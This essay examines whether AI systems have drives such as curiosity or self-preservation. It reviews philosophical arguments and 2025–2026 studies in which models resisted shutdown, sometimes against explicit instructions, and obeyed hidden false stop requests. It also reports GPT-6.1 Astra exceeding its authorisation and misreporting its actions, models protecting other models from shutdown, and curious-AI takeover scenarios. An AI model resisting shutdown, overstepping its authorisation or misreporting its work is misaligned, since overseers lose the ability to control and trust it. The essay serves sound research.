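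Ring and Orseau compared the knowledge-seeking agent with other agents by imagining a "delusion box", which lets an agent replace what it observes with the output of a program it has chosen. They argue that an agent that maximises a reward signal will use the box to show itself the highest reward, and that an agent that wants to make correct predictions will use it because its output is easy to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent will not use it consistently, because a program the agent chose can't surprise it as much as the world can. In this respect, a machine that values discovery may be harder to fool than one that values success. Hibbard adds that it would still be prone to unintended instrumental actions, since sensors and resources also help with discovery.

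The objection is weakest in how well its framework describes real machines. Hibbard says the basic version assumes that the agent cannot die, that its utility function never changes, and that it has enough computing power for every calculation. The first two assumptions exclude the cases that most concerned Omohundro, in which an agent protects its existence and its goals, and Hibbard uses more flexible versions to deal with them. The third is false of any trained system. A system that can't calculate everything relies on shortcuts, and it may keep using a shortcut that no longer helps. The agent that kept collecting shields where there were no monsters did this, and "drive" describes its behaviour better than "action".

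### What training selects for

Drexler's objection is about how people make AI systems. In *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026, he argues that people expect machines to have drives because every intelligent creature they have met evolved. An animal that dies young leaves no descendants, so animals' abilities either helped their ancestors survive and reproduce or came along with something that did, and all the rest depend on self-preservation.

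Training adjusts a model's internal settings to make it better at predicting text, answering questions or following instructions. Engineers then keep the designs, data and training methods that produce useful systems. None of these steps is meant to help a particular system survive. A dead animal also contributes nothing to later generations, whereas the training algorithm uses a poor answer to work out how to adjust the model.

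Drexler lists things that organisms must do but machines need not. An organism has to repair itself, stay alive and act on the world. Engineers can copy an AI system, update it from outside and start it only when they have a use for it. Many copies of a system can also share what each has learned, which Drexler calls *fleet learning*, so the knowledge doesn't depend on any one copy lasting.

Drexler thinks AI systems are better compared to domestic animals than to wild ones. Breeders selected cattle for milk and docility, which made the cattle less able to live without people. This kind of selection has its own dangers. Drexler worries more about systems that become very good at pleasing people, to people's harm, than about systems that try to escape, so if he is right, we should expect flattery to be the first sign of trouble.

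The comparison with animal breeding is imperfect because breeders started with animals that already had drives. Dogs still fear pain after thousands of years of domestication. AI systems have no wild ancestors, which helps Drexler's case, though he notes that language models reflect the ancestry of the people who wrote their training data.

Drexler accepts that instrumental convergence follows from its premises, but points out that one premise is that the system acts on final goals, not just that it can reason about them. If someone asks a language model how a robot might avoid being switched off, the model can work out a plan without adopting the robot's goal, just as a novelist can plan a murder for a character without wanting anyone dead.

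Drexler also argues that the two sides have different burdens of proof. People who say that capable AI will inevitably be a dangerous agent have to show this for every capable system, while Drexler has to show only that some capable systems could avoid it. This argument is fair when the question is whether a drive is necessary. It is less helpful for predicting what companies will build, because a safe design could exist without anyone using it.

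A more serious problem is that selection for one thing can produce creatures that want another, as the evolution of curiosity suggests. So even though training selects for useful work, trained systems may want other things besides being useful. Selecting for useful work does make it unlikely that all their abilities will be organised around survival, which is most of what Drexler claims.

Survival can also matter during training even when nobody selects for it. Burda and colleagues rewarded agents only for surprise and found that they learned to stay alive.

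### Drexler's concessions

Drexler allows that a machine could acquire something like a drive in several ways, including through designs that make it hold on to a goal and through the pursuit of profit by AI or corporate entities. Imitation and reinforcement learning matter most here, because developers use both to train language models. Through imitation, language models learn from text by and about people, most of whom want to stay alive and many of whom want power or money. A model that can continue such text has learned how these people think, and may behave like them when something in its situation triggers that pattern.

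Drexler maintains that a pattern of this kind differs from an animal's drive, because it depends on context and training can change it. An experimenter could test this by telling the same model, in many settings, that its work will stop in an hour. In some settings it might play the hero of a novel about robots, and in others it might sort invoices. If it objects only in the novel, it is imitating characters who would object. If it also objects while sorting invoices, and neglects them to protest, its behaviour has the persistence of a drive, wherever it came from. An imitated pattern and a drive therefore differ partly in degree, and a pattern that appears in almost every context would be a drive for practical purposes.

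In a footnote on reinforcement learning, Drexler accepts that training by trial and error in an environment can produce behaviour that preserves the system. But he points out that a reward in training adjusts the system's settings, and is not something the system accumulates and wants more of. Training a system to win a game does not by itself train it to want to play often, or at all.

The composing system shows what he means. Suppose listeners rate each quartet, and each rating changes how the system writes the next one. If nothing the system does affects whether another commission arrives, training never favours behaviour that brings in commissions. But suppose one training run covers a year, the score is the sum of all the ratings, and listeners who enjoy the system's company order more quartets. Two quartets rated 6 then add more to the score than one rated 10. Training would now favour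 a system that gets people to come back, and the music might get worse as a result.

Drexler's point about games depends on where a training run begins and ends. The longer the run, and the more the system can influence whether it keeps working, the more its training resembles the conditions in which animals evolved a drive to survive. Drexler calls the resulting behaviour "contingent agency" and thinks designers can prevent it because it comes from their choices. That is a reasonable hope, but the choices that produce this behaviour also make a system better at long projects such as finding a cure.

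### Whether programs have goals at all

The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that even the word "goal" misleads people about machines, because it has two meanings. The goals of evolved creatures are bundles of drives that stay the same across situations, belong to a single self and include a deep impulse to stay alive, while the goals of programs are narrow targets that depend on context and involve no self. Boudry thinks people who fear that AI will seek power treat a program's goals as if they were an evolved creature's.

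The distinction is useful, but it does not neatly divide animals from machines, because many human goals are also narrow and depend on context. Somebody who wants to finish a tax return by Friday, for example, will forget about that goal on Saturday. Boudry could answer that this goal ultimately serves deeper ones, such as staying out of prison. We would then need to know whether a machine's narrow targets also serve something deeper, which we can't tell from their narrowness alone.

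Boudry applies the same reasoning to deception. A moth whose wings mimic something else doesn't intend to deceive, but its genes spread if the mimicry works. Nothing about a language model's future depends on whether it fools anyone while in use, so Boudry concludes that it only appears to deceive.

Mules are a problem for this argument. They are almost always sterile, so a mule is very unlikely to pass on its genes, yet it gets hungry and frightened because selection acted on its ancestors. Similarly, a model's behaviour depends on what its training favoured, and if false answers that convinced a grader earned higher scores, training favoured such answers. Boudry could still reply that the mule's ancestors had to survive and the model's earlier versions did not, but that repeats Drexler's argument about selection, and distinguishing two meanings of "goal" adds nothing to it.

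Boudry also predicts that these systems will sit idle forever if nobody asks them anything. This is true of a chatbot, because the software around the model runs it only when a message arrives. But an engineer can write software that runs the model again after each of its own actions, without waiting for a message. Whether a system sits idle depends on that software, so it is weak evidence of what the model tends to do while it is running.

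The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow goes further in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A computer follows simple instructions, which can produce behaviour too complicated for anyone to predict, but Fortnow warns against mistaking this complexity for desire. In his view, a system that seems to pursue goals does so because of its training, and this isn't evidence that it has agency of its own. He worries more about how people will use AI.

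Readers of the post asked whether brains do anything other than compute, and if not, why computation can't give rise to desires. This is a good question because a description of the parts rarely rules out a description of the whole. Every cell in a hungry rat obeys the laws of chemistry, but we can still predict from its hunger that the rat will run faster. Fortnow also accepts that a system may behave as if it had goals, so his argument makes no prediction that distinguishes it from the opposing view, and a machine that locked its owners out would do the same damage whether it wanted to or was following instructions.

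In a reply that Boudry quotes, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, says that people who build AI talk about its motivations because doing so is "useful and predictive". Boudry objects that they treat such talk as the only way to make sense of the behaviour. Both may be right, because some words for motives predict better than others. A model with a drive to survive should object to being switched off in any setting, while a model imitating fictional characters should object mostly in settings that resemble fiction. Anyone who mistakes that imitation for a drive to survive will make bad predictions.

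### The argument from living needs

Other thinkers agree that present machines have no motives, and think this is because the machines aren't alive. Boden argued that robots won't take over because they don't care. In her view, computers have no needs, so nothing that happens can matter to them.

The cognitive scientists Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke turned this idea into two conditions for a machine to have purposes of its own. It must produce and maintain its own identity, as a cell does by building the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. It must also regulate its behavior to stay within the limits it can survive.

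The robot with the battery meets something like the second condition, since it goes to its charger before its power runs out. It fails the first because somebody can recharge it after its battery goes flat and it will be the same robot, whereas nobody can revive a rat that has starved. The rat has to keep acting to go on being a rat, and on this view that is why food matters to it.

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity*, apply these conditions to machines that make art. They imagine asking The Painting Fool, a program that paints portraits and comments on them, why it acts as it does. Even if it had to answer truthfully, its answers would never reach a reason of its own. It painted a portrait in a certain way because a newspaper article had set its simulated mood. It read the newspaper because its programmer told it to, and the programmer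 did this to give it a backstory that would make it seem more creative.

A curiosity rule doesn't solve this. In a project called Curious Whispers, small robots listened to one another's tunes, preferred those that were neither too familiar nor too strange, and made up their own when they heard nothing interesting. Someone watching might well call them curious. But Guckelsberger and colleagues ask why a robot should look for new tunes instead of hiding in a dark room. The robot's continued existence doesn't depend on the tunes, so they find no answer in its own situation, and the preference belongs to the designers.

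They conclude that a machine can own its goals only if those goals come from maintaining its own existence. A machine that maintained itself in a changing world would have to be creative in a basic sense, because it would face new dangers and need new responses to them. They suggest that empowerment might measure how well such a machine was doing, because an agent that has lost all influence over its surroundings can't keep itself going.

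A machine that met the conditions would have its own survival as its purpose, so it would value freedom from interference much more directly than a system that needs to stay on to find a cure. It still wouldn't have the freedom that Deutsch wants for a creative mind, because it couldn't choose to stop caring about its survival. If the argument is right, building a machine with its own motives is nearly the opposite of building one that accepts being switched off.

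The history of drive theory gives reason to doubt that creative motives come from survival needs. Harlow's monkeys worked at puzzles when they had no need to satisfy. Guckelsberger and colleagues could answer that exploring in safe times builds skills for dangerous ones, and they expect a system that keeps improving its position to develop more complex kinds of creativity. That would explain why evolution favoured curious monkeys, but it would not show that a monkey working on a puzzle is concerned about its survival. Most composers aren't concerned about theirs when they write music. If a motive can be a person's own when it no longer depends on survival, then survival can't be the test of whether a machine's motive is its own.

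The argument also doesn't imply that a machine without needs will write worse music. Guckelsberger and colleagues accept that many systems people call creative have no goals of their own, and they admit that nobody has bridged the gap between their minimal agents and human artists. Their one example of poor performance is Shimon, a marimba-playing robot that improvises with a human pianist and fails when the pianist departs from the agreed routine. They blame its fixed goals, but a robot could have the fixed goal of accompanying the pianist well and still vary how it does so. The example therefore counts only against fixed routines.

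### Motives without reward

Most of these views assume that a motive must serve something, whether a bodily need, a utility function or survival. Reinforcement learning researchers make a similar assumption about reward. Barto stresses that the learner is only part of an animal or robot. The reward signal comes from outside the learner but can come from within the same body, as it does in an animal's brain. The same learning process can therefore handle rewards for food and for novelty. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis conclude that no sharp line separates the two kinds of reward.

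The philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed that some motives have nothing to do with reward. They arise from how a system is built, which he called its architecture. A mechanism in the system detects a certain situation and produces a motive, much as a tap on the knee produces a kick. The system pursues the motive, perhaps ingeniously, but it doesn't expect to gain anything, and nothing in it registers a gain when it succeeds. Evolution could have given animals such mechanisms because the resulting behaviour taught them useful things, without the animals knowing this.

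A designer could build a drive into the cure system. Whenever two measurements of the same thing disagreed, a small program would add "find out why" to the system's list of things to do. The system would investigate without valuing knowledge for its own sake or working out whether the answer was likely to help with the cure. The rule that makes it test an unfamiliar compound one time in twenty is a cruder example, because it produces an action directly and leaves the system nothing to plan.

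Unlike a theory of reward, Sloman's proposal predicts that a motive can last without reward. If a system learned to investigate discrepancies because doing so led to reward, and it is still learning, the habit should fade once the reward stops. If the architecture produces the motive, there is no reward to withdraw, so the motive should last until somebody changes the mechanism. White's description of exploration as what an unoccupied animal does fits Sloman's proposal fairly well. Barto also allows that some motivation comes from innate mechanisms that trigger fixed patterns of behaviour, although Sloman's motives would not fix the behaviour.

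The proposal also fits the many AI systems that receive no reward after training. If such a system stops to check a strange result, the rewards it received in training may explain how it learned to do so. But it isn't checking in order to get a reward, unless training taught it to pursue reward.

### Telling the explanations apart

An experimenter could compare several of these ideas by putting an unfamiliar instrument in the cure system's laboratory. Suppose the system has good evidence that the instrument can't help with the disease, and that examining it would take an hour from the search for a cure. Whether the system examines it anyway depends on why it explores.

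| Why the system explores | What it does with the instrument | After a day spent on other new equipment | When its instructions describe it as a bored clerk and not a keen scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| It calculates what will help its task | Ignores it | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| It has a need for stimulation that it can satisfy | Examines it | Ignores it for a while | Examines it |
| Its architecture produces a motive to examine anything new | Examines it | Examines it | Examines it |
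| It imitates curious people in its training data | Examines it if the role suggests curiosity | Depends on how the character would feel | Probably ignores it |

The results would be harder to interpret than the table suggests. A calculating system might examine the instrument because it doubts the evidence that the instrument is useless, so the experimenter would have to make that evidence very strong. A system might also explore out of a habit from training, which would show up only with instruments like those it trained on. A single system could explore for several of these reasons at once.

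"Drive" fits a system that needs stimulation or has a built-in motive to examine new things, because that need or motive would take an hour from the search for a cure and would do so again on the next project. It does not fit a system that explores only because it calculates that exploring is useful, since that system stops when exploring is no longer useful. A system that explores by imitating people could belong to either group. A model that examined useless instruments in every role an experimenter gave it would have a drive to explore, even if it had learned that behaviour entirely from books about curious people.

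## What do current AI systems show?

Researchers have tested language models for these patterns by measuring how well they explore when a task calls for it, watching what they do without a task, and telling them to stop mid-task. Odd behaviour in such tests has at least four possible explanations. Training may have given the model a lasting drive, the behaviour may be a means of completing the task, the model may be imitating people in its training text, or it may be confused about what its instructions require.

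### Exploring when a task calls for it

In the computer game *Little Alchemy 2*, players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements in pairs to make new ones. The game has 720 elements, and only 1.3% of the possible pairs produce anything. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compared language models with 29,493 human players. In 500 attempts, people found 42 elements on average. GPT-4o found 35 and a small version of Llama 3.1 found 9, but OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before it answers, found 177.

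Pan and colleagues also estimated what guided these choices. A player can pick elements they have rarely used, which resembles the count bonus, or elements that lead to many new ones. For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements, while "alien" leads to only one. Most of the models tried rarely used elements but gave almost no weight to how many new elements a choice could lead to. o1 gave this more weight than people did. This need not reflect a desire for options, because every new element also counted towards the score, and a system that pursued only the score would have played the same way.

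The models in that study are old, but some later ones also explore badly, even in very simple tasks. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) offered people and models two equally good options many times. People divided their choices almost evenly, while the models usually stuck with the option they had tried first. At the most predictable settings, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched after only 3% of losses. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), models had 50 rounds to learn which of two partners was better at a job. They usually settled on one within the first few rounds, often the worse one. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports that simple search programs beat language models on every task tested.

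Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five models a problem much like the cure system's. Each model had 60 simulated laboratory tests to find the best of 160,000 protein variants. Every result included random error, so a high reading could come from a good variant or from chance. The model could use each test to try a new variant or recheck an old one. The researchers used one invented set of variants and data on two real proteins, including one called GB1, with names scrambled so that no model could answer from memory.

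| Searcher | Tests spent on old variants (invented set) | Value of final choice (invented set) | Value of final choice (GB1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0% | 7.69 | 4.90 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.1% | 7.67 | 6.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.9% | 7.62 | 4.78 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91.0% | 7.76 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 7.70 | 1.12 |
| Simple script | 23.8% | 7.87 | 6.09 |

The best possible value was 8.76. The script tries small changes to its best variant so far and re-tests that variant a fixed number of times. It beat every model on the invented set, although the researchers chose the number of re-tests afterwards, which gave it an advantage.

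Three of the models re-tested far too much. Even when the researchers removed the random error, so that repeating a test could reveal nothing new, these models spent at least half of their tests on variants they had already tested. So they were not calculating what would help the task. Confusion about the situation does not explain much of the re-testing, because giving the models a running summary of results, or a note on how the variants were related, changed the share of repeated tests by at most five percentage points.

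Giving the models a list of untried variants helped much more. It reduced re-testing in all three models, and on GB1 it closed most of the gap in quality between the script's final choices and those of DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without the list, these two had tested an average of only 2.4 and 3.9 different variants per campaign. They seem to have had trouble coming up with new variants rather than being unwilling to test them, although the list may also have acted as a hint to try more.

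Other tests show that recent models can explore well. *ExplorationBench* (Zhang, Xiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave ten systems a small programming language and a manual that was wrong about many of its rules. For example, an undocumented rule altered every number, so a program told to print 100 printed 127. The systems could run 48 test programs to find out how the language worked, and then had to solve programming problems without testing their answers. Before experimenting, no system solved more than 15.7% of these problems. Afterwards, Claude Opus 5 solved 89.0% in the best of its three runs and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 88.1%. When systems had the same number of turns to think but saw no results, none solved more than 11.0%.

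The systems also solved more problems when they chose their own experiments. The median system solved 67.4% of the problems after experiments it chose, but 41.2% when it had to repeat the experiments from its best run, in the same order and with the same results. After a fixed series of experiments chosen without regard to the system, it solved 5.7%. This supports one of Deutsch's claims, that a searcher does better if it can decide what to try next, but the researchers had still set the task. In a second test, involving the rules of logic, systems did equally well whether they chose their experiments or repeated earlier ones.

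These systems explored because the task required it, and the best ones used each result to choose the next experiment, as a system exploring for the sake of its task should. But they were unreliable. Kimi K3 solved 79.0% of the programming problems after one run and 5.7% after another. Every run used at least 45 of its 48 allowed experiments, so a lack of effort does not explain the difference, and a stronger drive to explore might have added nothing.

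### Time and tools but no task

*Look Before You Leap* tested how well models explore when exploration isn't a means to another task. It put them in three simulated worlds, including a household and a science laboratory, and told them to gather as much useful information as they could in 100 steps. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% of the places, objects and other facts that the researchers had listed as worth finding, GPT-4.1 found 49.3%, and Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, found 28.5%. After ordinary training on tasks, Qwen3-4B found only 18.8%. So training on tasks does not always instil a general drive to explore, and can even weaken exploration. But an instruction to gather information is itself a kind of task, so these figures measure how well models explore on request.

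In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) came closer to removing the task. He ran six models three times each and told them they could do what they wanted. They could save notes and send messages to a human operator, but could not act on the outside world. Each run had ten cycles, and the software started each new cycle with what the model had written in the last one.

The models gave themselves projects in seven of the 18 runs, experimented on their own thinking in four, and wrote philosophy about their own nature in the other seven. GPT-5 and o3 chose projects every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 chose philosophy every time. In one run, o3 began by studying ant colonies and then invented a search method in which simulated ants leave warning trails as well as attractive ones. It wrote a program to test the method but couldn't run it, so it worked through the code step by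 step and found four bugs. In another run, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted what it would do first in the next cycle, did something else, and called this a "fascinating result".

This apparent curiosity may come from Szeider's instructions, which described each model as "an autonomous, task-free agent designed for continuous exploration". In its run, o3 repeated those words when it set itself the objective of building a knowledge base "through continuous exploration", so it may have treated the description as its task. A better test would leave out the word "exploration", tell the model that doing nothing is fine, and give it a way to end the run. A model with a drive to explore should still explore under those conditions.

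The models' consistency suggests that training gave them stable habits. Szeider thinks GPT-5 and o3 are strongly biased towards completing tasks and producing finished work, which would explain why they made up tasks when they had none. He considers training on human text the most plausible explanation of the models' behaviour. The philosophical runs fit this explanation well, because people have written a great deal about what a thinking machine might say about itself.

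No model asked for more abilities, complained about its limits or tried to continue past the scheduled end of its run. This is some evidence against a desire for more options or for freedom from interference, since the models could at least have asked the operator for either. But the runs were short, nobody threatened to interrupt them, and the models had few ways to resist. The experiment provides weaker evidence about whether models want the freedom to choose their own goals, because the instructions gave them that freedom from the start.

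When a model is asked directly whether it wants autonomy, its answer may depend heavily on the conversation. Szeider also asked the models to rate their own experience from 1, meaning none, to 10, meaning as rich as a mature human's. Sometimes he gave a model another model's record to continue from, as though that record were its own past. Grok 4 rated itself 1.0 on average after its own runs and 9.3 after those of Claude Sonnet 4, as one would expect if it was continuing the character it found in the text. Before treating a stated wish for freedom as a lasting preference, an experimenter should check whether the model expresses it after many different conversations, and whether it will give anything up for it.

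### Telling a model to stop

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, tested how thirteen models respond to shutdown before they finish a task. Partway through a series of questions, each model learned that asking for the next one would start a program that shut it down. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with this program and continued the task. The highest rate of interference was 97%, despite an explicit instruction against this.

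The researchers think the models did this to complete the task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds such behaviour unsurprising, since the models were told to finish and had no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt them. It also argues that, apart from one model, most of the results are evidence against widespread resistance.

Another team used a similar set-up with Gemini 2.5 Pro to test whether the instructions caused this behaviour. They counted the model as obedient only if it immediately asked for the next question, which would shut it down. At first it did so in 7% of runs. When they told it beforehand to allow a shutdown, this rose to 84%. In the other 16%, the model's written reasoning mentioned the unfinished task and often raised the possibility that getting round the shutdown was the real puzzle. When the team told the model that allowing the shutdown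 took priority over every other instruction, it obeyed in all 1,000 runs.

It also obeyed every time when the same instruction added that its owners would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. Under the original instructions, it obeyed every time if the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also obeyed every time, in 500 runs of each kind. A strong drive to survive should have produced some resistance in these cases, especially when the model faced replacement. The results can't rule out a weak or rare drive, because even 1,000 runs without resistance are compatible with a true resistance rate of about 0.3%.

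The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often models resisted shutdown. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, an earlier report on the original experiment, describes telling models that allowing shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction", which reduced resistance but did not end it. Schlatter and colleagues were also surprised to find that models were less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put general rules, than when it was in the user's message. Confusion about priorities explains much of the resistance, but it probably doesn't explain every case in which a model ignores an instruction this explicit.

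People who accept these results still disagree about what they mean. Some say that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is what instrumental convergence predicts. On this view, a clear instruction outweighs the model's reason to stay on but does not remove it, and developers can't write an instruction for every harmful thing that might help with a task. Others reply that if a sentence can change the behaviour, people can control it. They worry more about a goal that a model acquires in training and carries from one job to the next, regardless of its instructions. The main question is whether people will be able to set a system's goals and limits reliably in words.

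### Shutdown in the middle of ordinary work

Part of the confusion may be about who is asking. A model at work reads files and web pages that anyone could have written, and a message telling it to stop may come from its owner or from an intruder. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) therefore gave models a way to check the sender's digital signature. The researchers inserted requests to stop at various points in recordings of software work and ran 63,000 tests on seven models.

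For comparison, they repeated some tests without the signature check. They also hid false requests in files that the models had to read, where the right response was to keep working. These are the results on one set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2:

| Model | Did not stop, check available | Did not stop, no check | Obeyed a hidden false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
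| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 looks fairly resistant to shutdown without the check and completely obedient with it. Its earlier refusals therefore probably reflected doubt about the sender, and the same caution protected it from nearly all the false requests. An experimenter who looked only at the middle column might mistake this good judgement for a desire to keep running. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped no matter who asked, which would make it easy for an intruder to disrupt.

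Doubt about the sender can't explain every refusal. In recordings of real developers at work, 61% of the responses that failed to comply came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. Another AI model sorted the reasons given, and found that in 26% of the refusals in these recordings, the model said the task came first. After a warning that it had used 95% of its computing budget and must stop, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Stated reasons can be wrong, however, and in just over half of the refusals in one of the other sets of tasks, the model kept working without giving a reason.

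The wording of the requests offers a better clue. One of the six messages told the model that the team had cancelled the task and would not use its changes. This message produced the least resistance in all three sets of recordings, although it never told the model to stop. On the developers' recordings, only 0.3% of responses to it failed to comply, compared with 2.7% for a plain order to stop. This is what we would expect if the model stayed on for the sake of the task, because a separate drive to stay on should not weaken when the task loses its point. The evidence is not conclusive, because the messages also differed in other ways, and in the tests without a signature check, an emergency order from a human overseer produced the least resistance.

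A habit of finishing things would also fit many of these results. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate of non-compliance on another set of tasks rose from 1.6% early in the work to 6.1% near the end. People often want to finish a job when it is nearly done, and a model might have picked this up from them, learned it from training that rewards completed tasks, or worked out that a little more effort would produce a usable result. But non-compliance does not always rise near the end. Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% to 2.9% over the same stretch, mainly because it treated the requests as suspicious less often.

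Some behaviour is harder to explain by a model's task. Fortune (2026) reports that University of California researchers found models acting to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggest that models may have learned from human text to protect others, which is the argument from imitation again. They also say models may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Neither explanation would require a model to value its own survival.

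### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of a task

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the next month, because the model went beyond what users had authorised. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In some tests, the model also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

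According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, GPT-6.1 Astra would continue with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when this could be unsafe. It had also become less likely to give up before completing a task, as OpenAI wanted. Jain said it was hard to keep a model within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* likewise describes a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unauthorised actions.

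A hypothetical example shows how the two could be connected. Suppose a model has 100 tasks, 20 of which need a tool it has no permission to use, and its owners would grant permission half the time. A model that always asks and accepts the answer finishes 90 tasks. One that never asks and uses the tools anyway finishes all 100. If training rewards only finished tasks, it favours the second model, even though neither model values freedom. Using unauthorised tools gives the model more options, and not asking avoids interference from its owners, but both matter only because they help it finish tasks.

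The most natural explanation of what OpenAI found is therefore that the model overstepped as a means to completing its task. But a learned drive to finish tasks would look much the same, and training could produce it in the same way. Imitation seems less likely to be the main cause, since this model did worse than its predecessor and both had presumably learned from much the same human writing. Confusion about what users had authorised may have contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much, because the published accounts don't include how often the model overstepped or how clear its limits were.

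To test whether the model uses unauthorised tools as a means to finish its task or because it has a drive to use them, OpenAI could give it tasks in which such a tool is available but plainly useless. A model that oversteps only to finish its task should leave the tool alone. If it used the tool anyway, it would have either a habit of using tools or a drive to do so. OpenAI could also state the limits more clearly and see whether the model stopped overstepping them.

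### An experiment on resistance to shutdown

Resistance to shutdown calls for a larger experiment, because the explanations agree about the usual case, in which a model has to stop before its task is done. They disagree about what would happen if one feature of that case changed:

| Why the model resists | The task is already finished | Another system will finish the task equally well | The instructions clearly put stopping first | The job is sorting invoices, not playing a robot in a story |
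|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has a drive to stay on | Resists | Resists | Probably resists | Resists |
| It has a drive to finish what it starts | Stops | Resists | Probably resists | Resists |
| Staying on is a means to getting the task done | Stops | Stops | Resists, unless it also values obedience | Resists |
| It imitates characters who resist | Depends on the character | Depends on the character | Depends on the character | Probably stops |
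| It is unsure which instruction matters more | Stops | May resist | Stops | Resists |

The tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini cover the columns about a finished task and clear priorities. The models stopped in both cases, which is the strongest evidence against a drive to stay on. Telling a model that a newer one will replace it does not fill the column about another system, because the model also needs to know that its replacement will do the same work. That test should also leave out a clear order to stop, since the order alone might make the model obey.

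The tests would also have to look like ordinary work, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to estimate the probability that each recording in the study came from a test. The average estimate for the developers' recordings was 43% before the request to stop and 79% after it. For the two sets of standard tasks, it was over 90% both before and after the request.

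In all these tests, the model's task came from its instructions. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model might resist shutdown more strongly for a goal it had acquired in training. To find out, researchers could train a copy of a model to care about tidy computer code, never mention this in its instructions, and tell it to stop during various jobs. If the copy stopped readily while sorting invoices but resisted while there was still code to tidy, it would be staying on to tidy the code. If it resisted during both jobs and the original model did not, training it to care about one thing would have made it resist shutdown more generally.

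## What should designers build in or leave out?

Designers have to decide what to put into a system before anyone has run all of these tests. Five proposals give them conflicting advice about drives and tasks:

| Proposal | What makes the system explore | Who chooses its task |
|---|---|---|
| Make curiosity a final goal | It values discovery for its own sake | The system, according to where it can learn most |
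| Fix the drives and vary the task | Hard-wired drives and the needs of the task | People, or a module that sets the system up for each task |
| Leave out goals | Nothing, because it only answers questions | People |
| Divide the work | Plans that people have approved | People |
| Grant freedom | Whatever it comes to care about | The system |

### A machine that wants to understand the universe

When Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023, he said the safest AI would be one that is "maximally curious and truth-seeking", as Fortune (2023) reported. He thought such an AI would favour humanity because people make the world more interesting, much as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into the AI, since somebody would have to decide whose morality to use.

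Musk extended the argument in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that a machine can't understand the universe unless it exists, so it would want intelligence to survive and spread. This is instrumental convergence, which Musk treats as a reason for hope. He said the machine would also want to see what becomes of humanity. Getting rid of people would free only enough material for a few more robots, and identical robots would teach it very little. Musk does not expect people to control machines far more intelligent than they are, and he says his plan only improves the chance of a good outcome.

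Patel replied that a machine might find something more interesting to do with the atoms people are made of. He said that humans also try to understand the universe, but they haven't helped chimpanzees spread. Musk answered that humans have at least set up protected areas for them.

The writer Scott Alexander makes a blunter objection in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity rarely benefits the flies. A curious machine might likewise let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group.

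Villar and colleagues simulated clinical trials in which random assignment cured fewer patients than the Gittins index did but was better at revealing which treatment worked. If a system built to cure patients valued only knowledge, it would choose random assignment because it would give no weight to the lost cures. It would also have no reason to make the drug once it knew which one worked.

The machine's interest in people might also run out. Suppose its interest followed the count bonus, so that the *N*th year of watching people was worth 1/√*N* as much as the first. If the machine could use the same resources for something worth 15% of that first year, it would stop keeping people in year 45. Musk could answer that people keep changing, so there will always be more to learn. But then the machine would have reason to favour whatever changed them most, which could mean favouring war over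 peace.

In a note to *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares similarly says that keeping humans around is not the most efficient way to satisfy curiosity. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from his and Yudkowsky's online supplement, adds that a machine interested in history could instead keep a digital record of how people's atoms were arranged.

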